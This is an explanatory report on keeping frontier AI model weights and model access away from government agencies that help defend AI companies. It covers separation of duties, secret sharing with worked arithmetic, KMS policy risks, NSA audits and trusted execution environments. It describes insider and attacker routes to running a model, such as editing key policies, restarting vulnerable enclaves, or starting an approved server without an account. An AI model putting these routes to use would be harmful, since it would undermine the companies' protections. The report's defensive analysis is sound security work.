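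The cap also works less well for a busy service. Suppose a model writes a million tokens per second in total, at about four bytes each. The company must then allow at least 32 Mbit/s out of the enclave, and a terabyte could leave at that rate in less than three days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They designed the standard mainly for companies that use models internally to automate AI research and can keep most of the output inside.

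The rules on people divide staff into five sensitivity levels, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers, needs a top-level escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. Sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval, at least one of them from the top level.

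The company uses its own clearance levels instead of government security clearances, so an NSA official with the highest government clearance would still need an escort unless the company had vetted the official itself. An escort could stop the official from plugging in a device, but may not understand what the official is typing.

The authors point to several places where companies may need the government:

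- vetting staff, because private companies cannot lawfully see all the records that the government can
- encryption devices for links between buildings, because only the government and its contractors can get the NSA's highest-certified models
- trusted chip suppliers, because companies without government contracts cannot use the Pentagon's programme for them
- possibly certifying buildings, because the authors are unsure whether a company's approval of its own building means much.

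The government could provide all of this without logging in to a machine that runs a model. A building inspector needs to walk through the rooms, but can do so before the company installs any servers. The list includes only measures that take years to prepare, so it covers little of the help the government might give during an attack.

The government's own draft guidance covers less. NIST, the American standards agency, took comments until 25 September 2026 on SP 800-239, a draft on the security of AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists insiders and tampered firmware among the threats NIST discusses. NIST recommends giving each user only the rights they need and having a person approve critical steps, such as putting a model into service. The draft leaves personnel, buildings, power and supply chains to a related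 project. It is voluntary, although Wiley Rein notes that NIST's guidance often ends up in government contracts.

### Does defence require the power to run the model?

A sceptic might argue that the whole attempt to separate defence from use is hopeless:

1. Defending a company's systems requires privileged access.
2. Privileged access includes the power to run the model.
3. Therefore, whoever defends the systems can run the model.

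The conclusion follows from the premises, but both are too broad.

Much defensive work requires no privileged access. Examples include the NSA's services to contractors and most of the help that Thiergart and colleagues want from the government. The need for privileged access is more plausible when an agency knows something it won't share. Suppose the NSA has learned how a foreign service hides its programs on servers. If the NSA described the method to the company, an employee might leak it, and the foreign service would switch methods. The NSA might therefore prefer to search the company's servers itself.

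The agency could avoid this by clearing a few company employees to receive the description and do the search. It could also install a sealed box that receives a one-way copy of the network traffic, compares it with secret descriptions and shows an alert when something matches. The box cannot send commands to the company's network, so it gives the agency no way to act there. The traffic copy would have to leave out login tokens and the model's answers. But the box cannot find a program that leaves traces only in a server's memory.

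Privileged access consists of several rights, which a company can often grant separately. Amazon's KMS, for example, has one permission for disabling a key and another for enabling it. Someone may have extensive rights over a firewall or a badge system without having any way to query the model. But on ordinary hardware, anyone with full rights over the servers that run the model, the login system, or the policy for the decryption key usually has a way to run the model.

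### Observation and stopping power

The best reply to the sceptic is to limit government defenders to watching systems and shutting off access. Officials would see alerts, connection records and lists of accounts. They could disconnect a server, disable an account or revoke a key. Only company staff could reconnect, re-enable or restore anything, or install software.

The NSA's DNS filter already works roughly like this. It monitors which sites a firm's computers look up and can block some of those sites, but it gives the NSA no way to log in to the computers. Its operator can do slightly more than block sites, because the filter could return a false address and send a computer to the wrong server, although encrypted connections normally detect the switch.

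Specialists in AI incidents recommend something similar for other reasons. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) bases its incident-response method on observing an AI system's behaviour and containing the parts that go wrong. It warns that responders who cannot tell how far an incident has spread may shut down the whole system unnecessarily. Saul (2026), who runs a team at Amazon's cloud division that helps customers respond to attacks, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking their service. A company that has done this can give officials a short list of switches for isolating those parts instead of an administrator's account.

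The company has to check what each switch actually does. Many systems put "disable" and "enable" in the same administrative role, so an official given the role can do both. A restart switch is riskier than a shutdown switch, because whoever controls what a server loads when it starts can control the server. Shutting down a server may also cause the system to start a replacement automatically, perhaps in a less protected building. The company can test each switch by pressing it and checking whether anyone has gained access rights.

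The ability to shut machines down is still a great deal of power. The CrowdStrike outage only stopped computers from working, but it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. An agency in a dispute with a company could threaten to switch off the company's service unless it let the agency use the model. The threat could lead the company's own staff to help the agency, which is one of the five routes. The company can reduce this risk by having each switch isolate only a few machines, or by making the isolation expire after a few hours unless a company employee renews it. Both measures also make the switch less useful against a real attacker.

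### Memory forensics and live incident response

Investigators often copy the whole memory of a suspect computer, a practice called memory forensics, because some malicious programs never write themselves to disk. This counts as observation, since it changes almost nothing on the machine. But the memory of a server that runs a model can contain users' questions, login tokens, the key to the weights and parts of the weights. The accelerators' memory contains the rest of the weights in readable form. An official who takes away a full copy may be able to run the model elsewhere.

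If the official already has a copy of the encrypted files, re-encrypting the weights with a new key doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts that copy.

Several changes would make memory forensics safer, each at some cost to the investigation:

- *The company copies and examines the memory, and officials see only the findings.* This requires company staff who know what to look for.
- *An approved program searches the memory on the spot and reports matches in a fixed format.* It finds only what its authors thought of.
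- *The company removes the weights and keys before officials look.* Unloading them may also destroy traces of the attacker.
- *Officials examine only machines that never receive the weights or keys.* This covers laptops, for example, but not the servers an attacker would most want to reach. The company would still have to cancel any login tokens found in the memory.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that decrypt data internally and prevent the server from reading the decrypted data. An investigator could then copy the server's ordinary memory without getting readable weights. But the same protection would hide a malicious program running inside the accelerator, so the investigator would have to rely on the accelerator's own report of what it is running.

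Live incident response fits the limit less well. During an attack, responders take steps nobody planned, such as installing a new tool, following the intruder to another machine and changing settings to lock the intruder out. Much of this requires administrator rights. A list of approved switches cannot cover these steps, because the attacker will look for whatever is missing from the list.

A company employee can type while an official watches and advises, so that the official never operates the system. This may be enough for some incidents. In CISA's exercise, the organisation learned how far the red team had got by analysing logs from individual machines, the internal network, outgoing traffic and logins. This work was all observation, which the organisation could do itself. Similarly, the guidance for AI incidents that the NSA (2026) helped to publish in October describes ten practices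 for organisations to carry out themselves, including how to contain and report an incident.

The arrangement fails if the employee at the keyboard is slow, unqualified or working for the attacker. An engineer under pressure at three in the morning will probably run whatever command the official suggests, so giving advice would be little different from running the commands directly. If the company suspects its own administrators, it may want outsiders to take over completely, which would give the officials every route to the model at once.

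The company can often avoid this choice by isolating the affected machines before investigating them, but it loses some of its service and may alert the intruder. If it must keep the servers that run its model connected, it needs enough responders of its own to be on call at any hour, and the agency must be willing to trust them with secret information about the attacker.

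## Separation of duties and split keys

Even if officials can only watch systems and switch them off, somebody must start the servers, manage the keys and decide who may use the model. Separation of duties means dividing sensitive tasks like these so that no one person can complete them alone. Banks have long done this with safe-deposit boxes, which open only with both the customer's key and the bank's.

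### Where the principle comes from

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea into computer security in 1975, in a list of eight design principles. Under *separation of privilege*, a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because a single mistake or disloyal person cannot open it. They credited the point to Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, and noted that the two keys could belong to different organisations as well as different people. Under *least privilege*, every user and program gets only the rights its work requires.

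In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney argued that military rules aimed mainly to protect secrets, while businesses mainly wanted to prevent fraud and error in their records. Accountants guarded against both by dividing a purchase into steps, such as ordering the goods, recording their arrival and approving the payment, and giving the steps to different people. A clerk then needed accomplices to pay a fake supplier.

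Clark and Wilson turned this practice into rules for software. Under one rule, a person who approves a program and controls the list of who may run it may not run it. They knew that employees could still defeat the scheme by colluding, and suggested choosing the people for a task at random so that would-be partners could not count on working together.

Their paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The sponsors included the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year, and one of the NSA's computer security centres.

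NIST's current catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, contains these ideas as three separate controls:

- *Separation of duties* (AC-5) tells an organisation to list the duties that different people must hold and to assign access rights to match. For example, staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records.
- *Least privilege* (AC-6) is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle under its original name.
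- *Dual authorisation* (AC-3(2)) makes a system carry out chosen commands only after two authorised people approve.

NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person when an emergency needs an immediate response.

Thiergart and colleagues apply dual authorisation to operations on the weights and the keys that protect them. To enforce it, they would accept either approval software that holds each request until a second person agrees, or *split knowledge*, in which each person holds only part of the key. Split knowledge is harder to get around, because an administrator may be able to turn off the software's check but cannot obtain the whole key from one part by changing settings.

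### Which pairs can run the model

Suppose a company divides the work of running a model among five parties. One stores the encrypted weights, one controls the keys, one supplies and administers the servers, one approves the accounts that may query the model, and one audits the logs. Each party fully controls its own part and has no rights over the others. The party that approves accounts is not allowed to have one.

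Suppose also that the hardware hides a running model from the servers' administrators, and that the KMS releases the key only to servers running approved software. On ordinary hardware, the administrators could run the model without a partner.

| Pair | Can they run the model? | How, or what they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and keys | Yes | They decrypt a copy and run it on a rented server |
| Weights and servers | No | They lack the key |
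| Weights and account approval | Yes | The approver gives the partner an account |
| Weights and audit | No | They lack the key |
| Keys and servers | Yes | They change the key policy to trust a server of theirs, which loads the weights like any other |
| Keys and account approval | Yes | The approver gives the partner an account |
| Keys and audit | No | They lack the weights |
| Servers and account approval | Yes | The approver gives the partner an account |
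| Servers and audit | No | They lack the key |
| Account approval and audit | Yes | The approver gives the partner an account, and the partner ignores the evidence |

Six of the ten pairs can run the model. Four of these include the party that approves accounts, although that sounds like the most clerical of the five jobs. The company can block those four by requiring a further, independent approval for each new account. The other two pairs both include the party that controls the keys.

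An agency counts as one party, however many of these jobs its staff do. It could store the encrypted weights, administer the servers and audit the logs without having a key or an account. But the company would then rely heavily on the hardware and have no independent record of what the agency did with the servers. Giving the agency only storage or only auditing would be safer.

The table assumes that every stored copy of the weights is encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if a company trains a model outside protected hardware, the finished weights are unencrypted at first. They advise destroying the unencrypted copies once the encrypted version is ready. Until then, whoever looks after the training storage can copy the weights without a key.

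### Splitting a key among several people

If a company cut a key in half and gave the halves to two people, each would know half the digits, which makes the rest easier to guess. If either person lost their half, the key would be gone.

In 1979, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, called secret sharing. The company chooses how many people will hold shares of the key and how many of them must act together to recover it. Any group that meets this second number, called the quorum, can recover the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

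The simplest useful case has three holders and a quorum of two. The secret is the height of a straight line at x = 0, and each holder gets the line's height at a different nonzero value of x. Any two holders can work out the line and therefore the secret, but one holder can't, because it takes two points to determine a line.

Take 7 as the secret. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts, so 22 becomes 5. The person who makes the shares picks a slope at random from 0 to 16. Suppose it is 5. The line is

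f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17)

| Holder | x | 7 + 5x | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Ben | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Chloe | 3 | 22 | 5 |

Ana knows that the line has height 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12, and if it were 7, the slope would be 5. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits her share with exactly one slope, and all 17 slopes were equally likely. So she has a 1 in 17 chance of guessing the secret, the same as someone with no share. More computing power doesn't help, because her share contains no information about the secret.

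The same is true of Ben and Chloe, because 17 is a prime number. 0 must also be a possible slope, because otherwise Ana could rule out 12 as the secret.

Any two holders can recover the secret:

- *Ana and Ben.* The height goes from 12 to 0 in one step, so the slope is −12, which is 5 modulo 17. One step back from Ana's point gives 12 − 5 = 7.
- *Ana and Chloe.* The height goes from 12 to 5 in two steps. The change is −7, which is 10 modulo 17, so the slope is 5. One step back from Ana's point again gives 7.
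- *Ben and Chloe.* The height goes from 0 to 5 in one step, so the slope is 5. Two steps back from Ben's point give −10, which is 7 modulo 17.

Real keys work the same way with much larger numbers. A typical key has 256 binary digits, so someone with too few shares would have to guess among about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. For a larger quorum, the company uses a curve that takes more points to determine, such as a parabola for a quorum of three.

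Whoever splits a key into shares sees the whole key first. If an agency generated the key and handed out the shares, it could keep a copy and ignore the quorum. To prevent this, the company can generate the key inside its own HSM, or use a method in which the holders create their shares jointly and nobody ever has the whole key.

### Rebuilding the key or using it in pieces

When Ana and Ben combine their shares, the full key exists on the machine they use. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and use it later without them. Many companies reduce this risk by having a hardware security module (HSM) combine the shares. Each holder inserts a smart card, and the device rebuilds the key internally without revealing it.

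In *threshold decryption*, each holder uses their share of the key to do part of the decryption, and a computer combines the results without anyone rebuilding the key.

One common kind of encryption attaches a number, c, to each locked message. Unlocking the message requires c multiplied by itself as many times as the secret key, which in this example means c⁷. Ana calculates c¹² from her share and Chloe calculates c⁵ from hers, and they send in the results. The computer raises Ana's result to the power 10 and Chloe's to the power 8, then multiplies them:

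(c¹²)¹⁰ × (c⁵)⁸ = c¹⁶⁰ = c⁷

The last step works because exponents in this system also wrap around at 17, and 160 divided by 17 leaves a remainder of 7. The powers 10 and 8 are public and depend only on which holders take part. The computer now has c⁷, which unlocks this one message, but nobody has calculated the secret itself. With numbers of realistic size, working out Ana's share from her result is also impractical.

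Threshold decryption protects the long-term key better than rebuilding that key from its shares, but it does less to protect the weights. It would normally be used to decrypt a second key, which decrypts the weights. The server then holds the second key in full, so anyone who can read the server's memory can copy it without the quorum's approval.

A quorum is also too slow to approve every new server, because three people cannot meet each time the company starts one. It is more practical for the quorum to approve a rule, such as one that allows servers running a certain version of the software to have the key. The KMS then applies the rule automatically, so the rule needs as much protection as the key.

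### Whoever can edit the policy

The main weakness in key custody is the KMS's policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that anyone who may edit it can, in effect, decrypt the weights. They describe an intruder who takes over a company's administrator account at a cloud provider. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key protects them, adds themselves to the policy for that key, and asks the KMS to decrypt. The intruder doesn't have to break the encryption or approach anyone who holds a share of a backup key.

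Clark and Wilson's rule would forbid the person who edits the policy from using the key, but the editor could still authorize a friend to use it. Editing the policy therefore needs a quorum too, and so does changing the list of people who may edit it. Otherwise one administrator could appoint three new approvers and have them approve a policy change.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the KMS. In each one, somebody different ends up with the power to decrypt.

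| Where the KMS runs | Who holds the power | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the company's account at the cloud provider that runs the model | The company's cloud administrators, and the provider | Convenient, and may already support checks on protected hardware | Anyone who takes over the account or the provider can decrypt the weights |
| On a machine the company owns | The staff who administer that machine | An intruder in the cloud account cannot edit the policy | The company must build a secure KMS and protect the connection to it |
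| Inside the protected hardware that runs the model | Whoever approves the software that runs there, and the hardware's maker | The key never leaves that hardware | The company must build the KMS and find a way to store the key |

In the first case, the cloud provider could bypass the policy because it has physical and network access to its own KMS. Moving the KMS to the company's own machine shuts out an intruder in the cloud account, but the new machine also has administrators, and one of them could be dishonest or have their password stolen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the move eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong.

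The third option uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of hardware whose memory the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this option. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a KMS that keeps the key in the TEE's encrypted memory would lose it if the machine stopped, for example in a power cut. The company would therefore want a backup, and whoever held the backup could decrypt the weights. Secret sharing would be a good way to split the backup among several people, since they would rarely need it.

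If an agency offers to run a company's KMS as part of helping it manage keys, the company should refuse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone but the model's owner controls the KMS, and only software policies restrict them, they can decrypt the weights once they have the encrypted files. The agency could still read the policy and disable keys, which is all that defensive work on keys requires.

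For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS disconnected and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. A policy edit would then be useless until someone connected the KMS, and if that person worked for the company, the agency would need their help. This works better for a model that runs on a few servers for months at a time than for one that serves the public.

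### How much a quorum helps

Suppose 20 administrators can each decrypt the weights alone, and each has a 1% chance of turning against the company. The chance that all 20 stay loyal is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one turns is about 18%.

Now suppose five people hold shares and any three can decrypt the weights. If each still has a 1% chance of turning, independently of the others, the chance that at least three turn is

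10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five, and the result is about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The quorum reduces the risk from the company's own staff by a factor of roughly 18,000.

This result depends almost entirely on the five people deciding independently. If they all belong to one agency and follow its orders, a 1% chance of an improper order becomes a 1% chance that the quorum is defeated, a thousand times higher than before. Enlarging the quorum doesn't help, because the agency's director can order 30 people to act as easily as three.

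| Arrangement | Chance that someone can misuse the key |
|---|---|
| 20 administrators, each able to act alone | 18% |
| Quorum of 3 out of 5 independent people | 0.001% |
| Quorum of 3 out of 5 people in one agency | 1% |
| Quorum of 3 out of 5, with two people from an agency, two from the company and one from an outside auditor | 0.03% |

The last two rows count only improper orders, with a 1% chance in each institution. In the last row, two institutions must give improper orders together, because any two hold at least three shares. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than any single figure.

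Approvers can also fail together without orders or bad intentions. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from a wallet at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, although several people had to approve each transfer. The thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had tampered with the approvers' software so that it displayed a routine transfer while the approvers were signing over control of the wallet.

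A company's login system creates a similar weakness. An administrator who can reset passwords could log in as three different approvers and make up a quorum alone. The approvers therefore need devices that the administrator cannot replace, such as smart cards issued in person.

### Which institutions should hold the shares

A company can exclude an agency only if the agency's staff hold fewer key shares than the quorum. With a quorum of three out of five, they can hold at most two. The other three holders can then act without them, so the agency cannot block the company either.

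Adding a second agency doesn't make the quorum much more independent if both agencies answer to the same president. The NSA and the Department of Energy have different directors and habits, which may help against a rogue director but would do little against an order from the White House. At least one necessary share must belong to someone who can refuse such an order and does not depend on the government for a job or a contract.

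The simplest solution is to give the agency no shares of the key. A quorum of company employees protects against one dishonest engineer, and officials don't need to decrypt the weights to defend them. Giving the government a share could be justified only if the government should also be able to restrain the company. People who worry that a company's leaders could misuse its models, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do, might want the government to have that power.

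Ordinary secret sharing cannot require one approval from each institution, because it treats all shares alike. The company can add this requirement by splitting the secret twice. It first picks a random number, such as 3, and subtracts it from the secret, 7, modulo 17, which leaves 4. It then splits the 3 into shares for its own staff and the 4 into shares for the agency's. Using the key now requires a quorum from each side. But either side can also block the other, so an agency in a dispute with the company could refuse to approve anything until the company gave way.

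A third institution can break the deadlock. The company, the agency and an outside body would each hold one share of the key, and any two shares would be enough to run the model. The company and the outside body could then run it without the agency, but the agency would need help from one of them. Each institution could also divide its own share internally.

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system (DNS), already relies on outside key-holders to protect the key that authenticates the top level of the DNS. At each of the two sites that hold the key, seven volunteers from different countries, none of whom work for ICANN, guard access to the smart cards that activate it. At least three of them must be present to use the key. They meet only about four times a year. An AI company could wait that long to change its key policy, but probably not to make urgent repairs.

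### The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, showed how much one administrator can take. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), a since-declassified audit, reports that he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. According to the journalist Marcy Wheeler, quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, he had access both to maintain and configure the agency's computers and to use removable media to move data on or off them.

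Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) describes a two-person rule that the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, introduced after the Snowden leaks. The rule required a colleague's approval for any access to sensitive information. It was one of 40 reforms the NSA was supposed to finish by June 2015. That month, the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

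The auditors checked seven of the reforms in 2016 and concluded that the NSA had carried out two, partly carried out two, and not effectively carried out three. The two-person rule was among the partial ones, although Government Executive (2017) listed it as implemented. At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment in the rooms the rule covered, so a person who got into one of those rooms would have met few further obstacles.

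The NSA had also lost track of who its administrators were. Before the reforms, it listed them in a spreadsheet that staff updated by hand, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. Officials revoked some users' privileged access and made them reapply, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. The number of people allowed to move data on removable media also grew for a year after the NSA had marked the reform meant to reduce it as complete.

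The NSA replied that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that it was proud of its progress. The auditors accepted that the reforms had reduced some of the risk. But in 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had still not properly applied two-person controls to its data centres and equipment rooms. That July, management agreed with all the inspector general's recommendations (NSA, 2018). A year later the inspector general was still citing rooms without proper two-person controls (Defense One, 2019).

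The published audit is heavily redacted, and the NSA may have fixed these problems since 2019. Still, the NSA had not finished the changes six years after one of the largest leaks in its history, even though its director had ordered them and Congress was watching. An AI company that adopts a two-person rule should regularly test the rule by having one person try to get in alone. It should also keep an exact list of its administrators, since it cannot divide their powers without knowing who they are.

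The NSA meant the rule to protect its secrets from its own staff, so even a perfect version would not have restrained the agency itself.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The American armed forces have long separated guarding a weapon from being able to use it. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, and American officials worried that allied troops or a rogue officer might use one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for these weapons. Troops could then store, guard and move the weapons without being able to arm them. Later PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

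PALs excluded the allied forces as institutions. A European general could order every soldier under his command to cooperate and still not have the code, because the United States held it. PALs do not exclude the American armed forces as a whole, because the president can order the code released and commands both the people who hold it and the people who guard the weapon. An AI company that keeps its keys from a government agency is in much the same position as the United States was with its allies.

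A lock like this also depends on people using it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had left the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied it.

The comparison fails because software can be copied. A stolen bomb is missing from its bunker, and the thief has only one, with the lock still inside it. Someone who copies encrypted weights leaves the original in place, and can make unlimited further copies and wait years for a chance to get the key. The thief can also try keys on their own machine, where no limit on wrong guesses applies, so only the strength of the encryption protects the copy.

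Unlocking weights is also much harder to undo than unlocking a weapon. A weapon armed by mistake can be locked again, but someone who has a decrypted copy of the weights can still run it after the company changes the key, disables the account and dismisses the whole quorum.

The most serious difference is how often each lock has to be opened. A nuclear weapon can serve as a deterrent while staying locked for its entire life. A model is useful only while it runs, which requires the accelerators to have the weights in readable form. So unlike troops guarding a weapon locked by a PAL, the people who defend an AI company's servers are guarding machines on which the weights are already unlocked.

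## Confidential computing: running a model on machines whose administrators are not trusted

Confidential computing uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to hide data from a machine's administrators even while the machine processes it. This could stop an agency that maintains a company's servers from copying the weights, but the agency might still be able to ask the model questions.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker fully controls every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE. This assumption fits a government defender, because an official who maintains servers may legitimately control most of them.

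### How a sealed server gets the weights

In the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025, each server has an ordinary part, which the operator controls, and a sealed part, the TEE, which contains the program that runs the model. The ordinary part starts the TEE and carries data to and from it over a single channel. The TEE has no other link to the outside world, so it needs the operator's software to reach the storage, the KMS and the customers, and must encrypt anything the operator shouldn't see.

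Starting a model takes seven steps:

1. *Isolation.* The operator's software asks the processor to set up a TEE. The hardware then stops every other program, including the operating system, from reading the TEE's memory. It also turns off debugging tools, which could otherwise pause the program and show what it is doing.
2. *Measurement.* The machine calculates a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software in the TEE. Changing a single character of the software produces a completely different measurement.
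3. *Attestation.* The TEE creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the public key and the measurement into a document and signs it with a secret key of its own.
4. *The KMS check.* The TEE sends the document to the KMS, which checks the signature. The KMS also compares the measurement with its key-release policy, the rule stating which software may have the key to the weights.
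5. *Key release.* If both checks succeed, the KMS encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it back. The operator's software carries this message but cannot open it, because only the TEE has the private key.
6. *Decryption.* The TEE copies the encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them in its own memory.
7. *Transfer.* The TEE sends the weights over an encrypted link to the accelerators, which decrypt them and keep them in protected memory.

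The program contains no secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it as a general loader that can run many different models, and warn that anyone who has the file could take it apart and find any key hidden inside. The program receives all its secrets after attestation, so an operator can keep a copy and start it as often as they like.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes nearly the same sequence but divides the checking among several services. One receives the request, another compares the evidence with a list of known-good measurements, and a third stores the key. The service that compares the evidence can pass an accelerator's evidence to a service that NVIDIA runs. A company that uses this option depends on NVIDIA to answer honestly and keep the service running.

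### Extending the seal to the accelerators

Accelerators do most of the arithmetic, so the weights have to leave the main processor's TEE. If they leave in readable form, the TEE does little to protect them.

The better solution is an accelerator with its own TEE. It decrypts the weights internally, turns off its debugging features and signs its own attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two versions. In one, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, as in the steps above. In the other, the accelerator gets the key directly from the KMS, so the main processor handles only encrypted data. The second version is easier to protect because less software handles the decrypted weights.

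If the accelerator has no TEE, the company can allow only the main processor's TEE to connect to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this not completely secure, because the weights cross the connection unencrypted.

Their design doesn't cover the links between accelerators, and a frontier model usually needs more than one accelerator. Newer hardware partly closes this gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that in a server with eight Blackwell B200 accelerators, encryption also covers the links between them.

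### What attestation proves

A valid attestation answers some questions about a server and leaves others open.

| Question | Does attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did genuine hardware sign the document? | Yes, unless someone has stolen a signing key |
| Which program did the TEE load? | Yes |
| Are the debugging tools off? | Yes, if the KMS checks for this |
| Can anyone else open the key the KMS sends? | Yes: only the TEE that made the public key can open it |
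| Does the program have flaws or back doors? | No, someone has to examine the code |
| Who started the server, and why? | No |
| Who is sending the questions? | No |
| How many other copies are running? | No |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trusted computing and related methods, describes the resulting guarantee as a certificate that a stated output came from running a stated program on a stated input. The certificate would still be valid if a government official had written the input without permission.

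Attestation also depends on the policy that uses it. Google's Confidential Space, a TEE service for cloud customers, has a debug version that lets developers look inside. The British security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service and pointed out that a customer who left one check out of an access policy could give the debug version the same access as the sealed one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a program can decrypt the weights in debug mode, someone can probably decrypt them outside the TEE.

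Old software causes a similar problem. If a company fixes a serious flaw in its program and installs the new version everywhere, but forgets to remove the old version's measurement from the key-release policy, an attacker could start the old version, let it receive the key, and use the flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". A defender who scans the company's software for weaknesses might be among the first to know about the flaw, so the company should remove the old measurement as soon as it replaces the program.

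### Which role is trusted with what

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work of running a sealed model among several roles and lists what each must not have.

| Role | Controls | Must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, the software in the TEE, the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's machines, stored data and operational logs |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware updates, network, storage, monitoring, incident response | Readable weights, keys, the TEE's memory |
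| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, the KMS and its HSM | Administration of the servers, by default |
| Data owner | Who may use the model, what data may go in | Readable weights, keys |
| Application developer | Login checks, handling of questions and answers | Readable weights, keys |

The platform operator does much of the work that a government defender might do. A second edition of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, for clusters of servers, adds collecting security logs and controlling changes to the operator's duties. If the hardware works, an agency could do all of this without being able to read the weights.

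The agency must not also control key release or act as the data owner or application developer, because anyone who controls the servers and either the keys or account approval can run the model. The data owner decides who may use the model, and the application developer writes the code that checks whether a user is allowed.

NVIDIA wrote this for a business that runs another company's model on its own machines. An AI company that serves its own model would be the model provider, the data owner and the application developer at once, and could put a separate team in charge of releasing the keys.

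NVIDIA also lists what the design does not protect against:

- *Malicious software in the TEE.* The hardware reports accurately which program is running, even if someone has designed the program to leak the weights.
- *Flaws in the program that runs the model.* A specially written input could exploit a bug and take control of the program from the inside.
- *Logging by the application.* The program could record questions and answers in a file that the operator can read.
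- *A compromised administrator of attestation or key release.* This person can approve any program, including one they wrote themselves.
- *Side channels.* These are indirect clues, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses, from which an observer can sometimes work out secret data.
- *Physical attack* on the machines.
- *Denial of service.* The operator can still turn off the server or cut its network connection.

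The last item is a weakness for a business that needs its model to stay online, but it also means that defenders can still stop a model running in a TEE. The side channels are more worrying here, because an official who monitors servers collects timing and power data as part of the job.

### A genuine copy in the wrong hands

Suppose an agency maintains the servers in a company's data centre. Its officials have no accounts for the model, and they cannot read a TEE's memory or edit the key-release policy. The company checks customers' accounts on its website, then forwards their questions to the servers. The program in the TEE answers any question that reaches it, so an official who can send questions directly to the servers could use the model without an account.

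One of the officials wants to use the model:

1. The official starts a spare server and loads the company's approved program, using the same file as every other server.
2. The hardware measures the program and signs a genuine attestation.
3. The KMS sees genuine hardware, an approved program and no debugging tools, so it releases the key.
4. The program copies the encrypted weights from storage, decrypts them and loads them into the accelerators.
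5. The official types a question into the channel that leads to the TEE, and the model answers.

The official has not forged a signature, broken any encryption or seen the weights. Every check gave the correct result, because the server is running the company's software on sealed hardware. The TEE has blocked only one of the five routes to an answer, copying the weights and running them elsewhere. The official can still start another copy on the company's machines.

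The official might not need the spare server. The operator's software is at the other end of the channel to every TEE in the building, so the official could slip a question in among the customers' questions on a server that is already running.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that people with access to a cloud's control plane can often duplicate services even when they cannot log in to the machines, and they recommend restricting that access too. But their design is meant to keep the weights and customers' data confidential, and running an extra copy of the model reveals neither.

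Encrypting questions from the customer to the TEE prevents the operator from reading them. An official can still use the model by encrypting their own questions the same way a customer does.

#### Checking callers inside the TEE

To exclude the agency, the program in the TEE must itself refuse questions from people without permission. For example, the company's account service could sign every question it accepts, and the program could check the signature before passing the question to the model. An official who connects directly to the server can bypass a check on the website, but not one inside the TEE.

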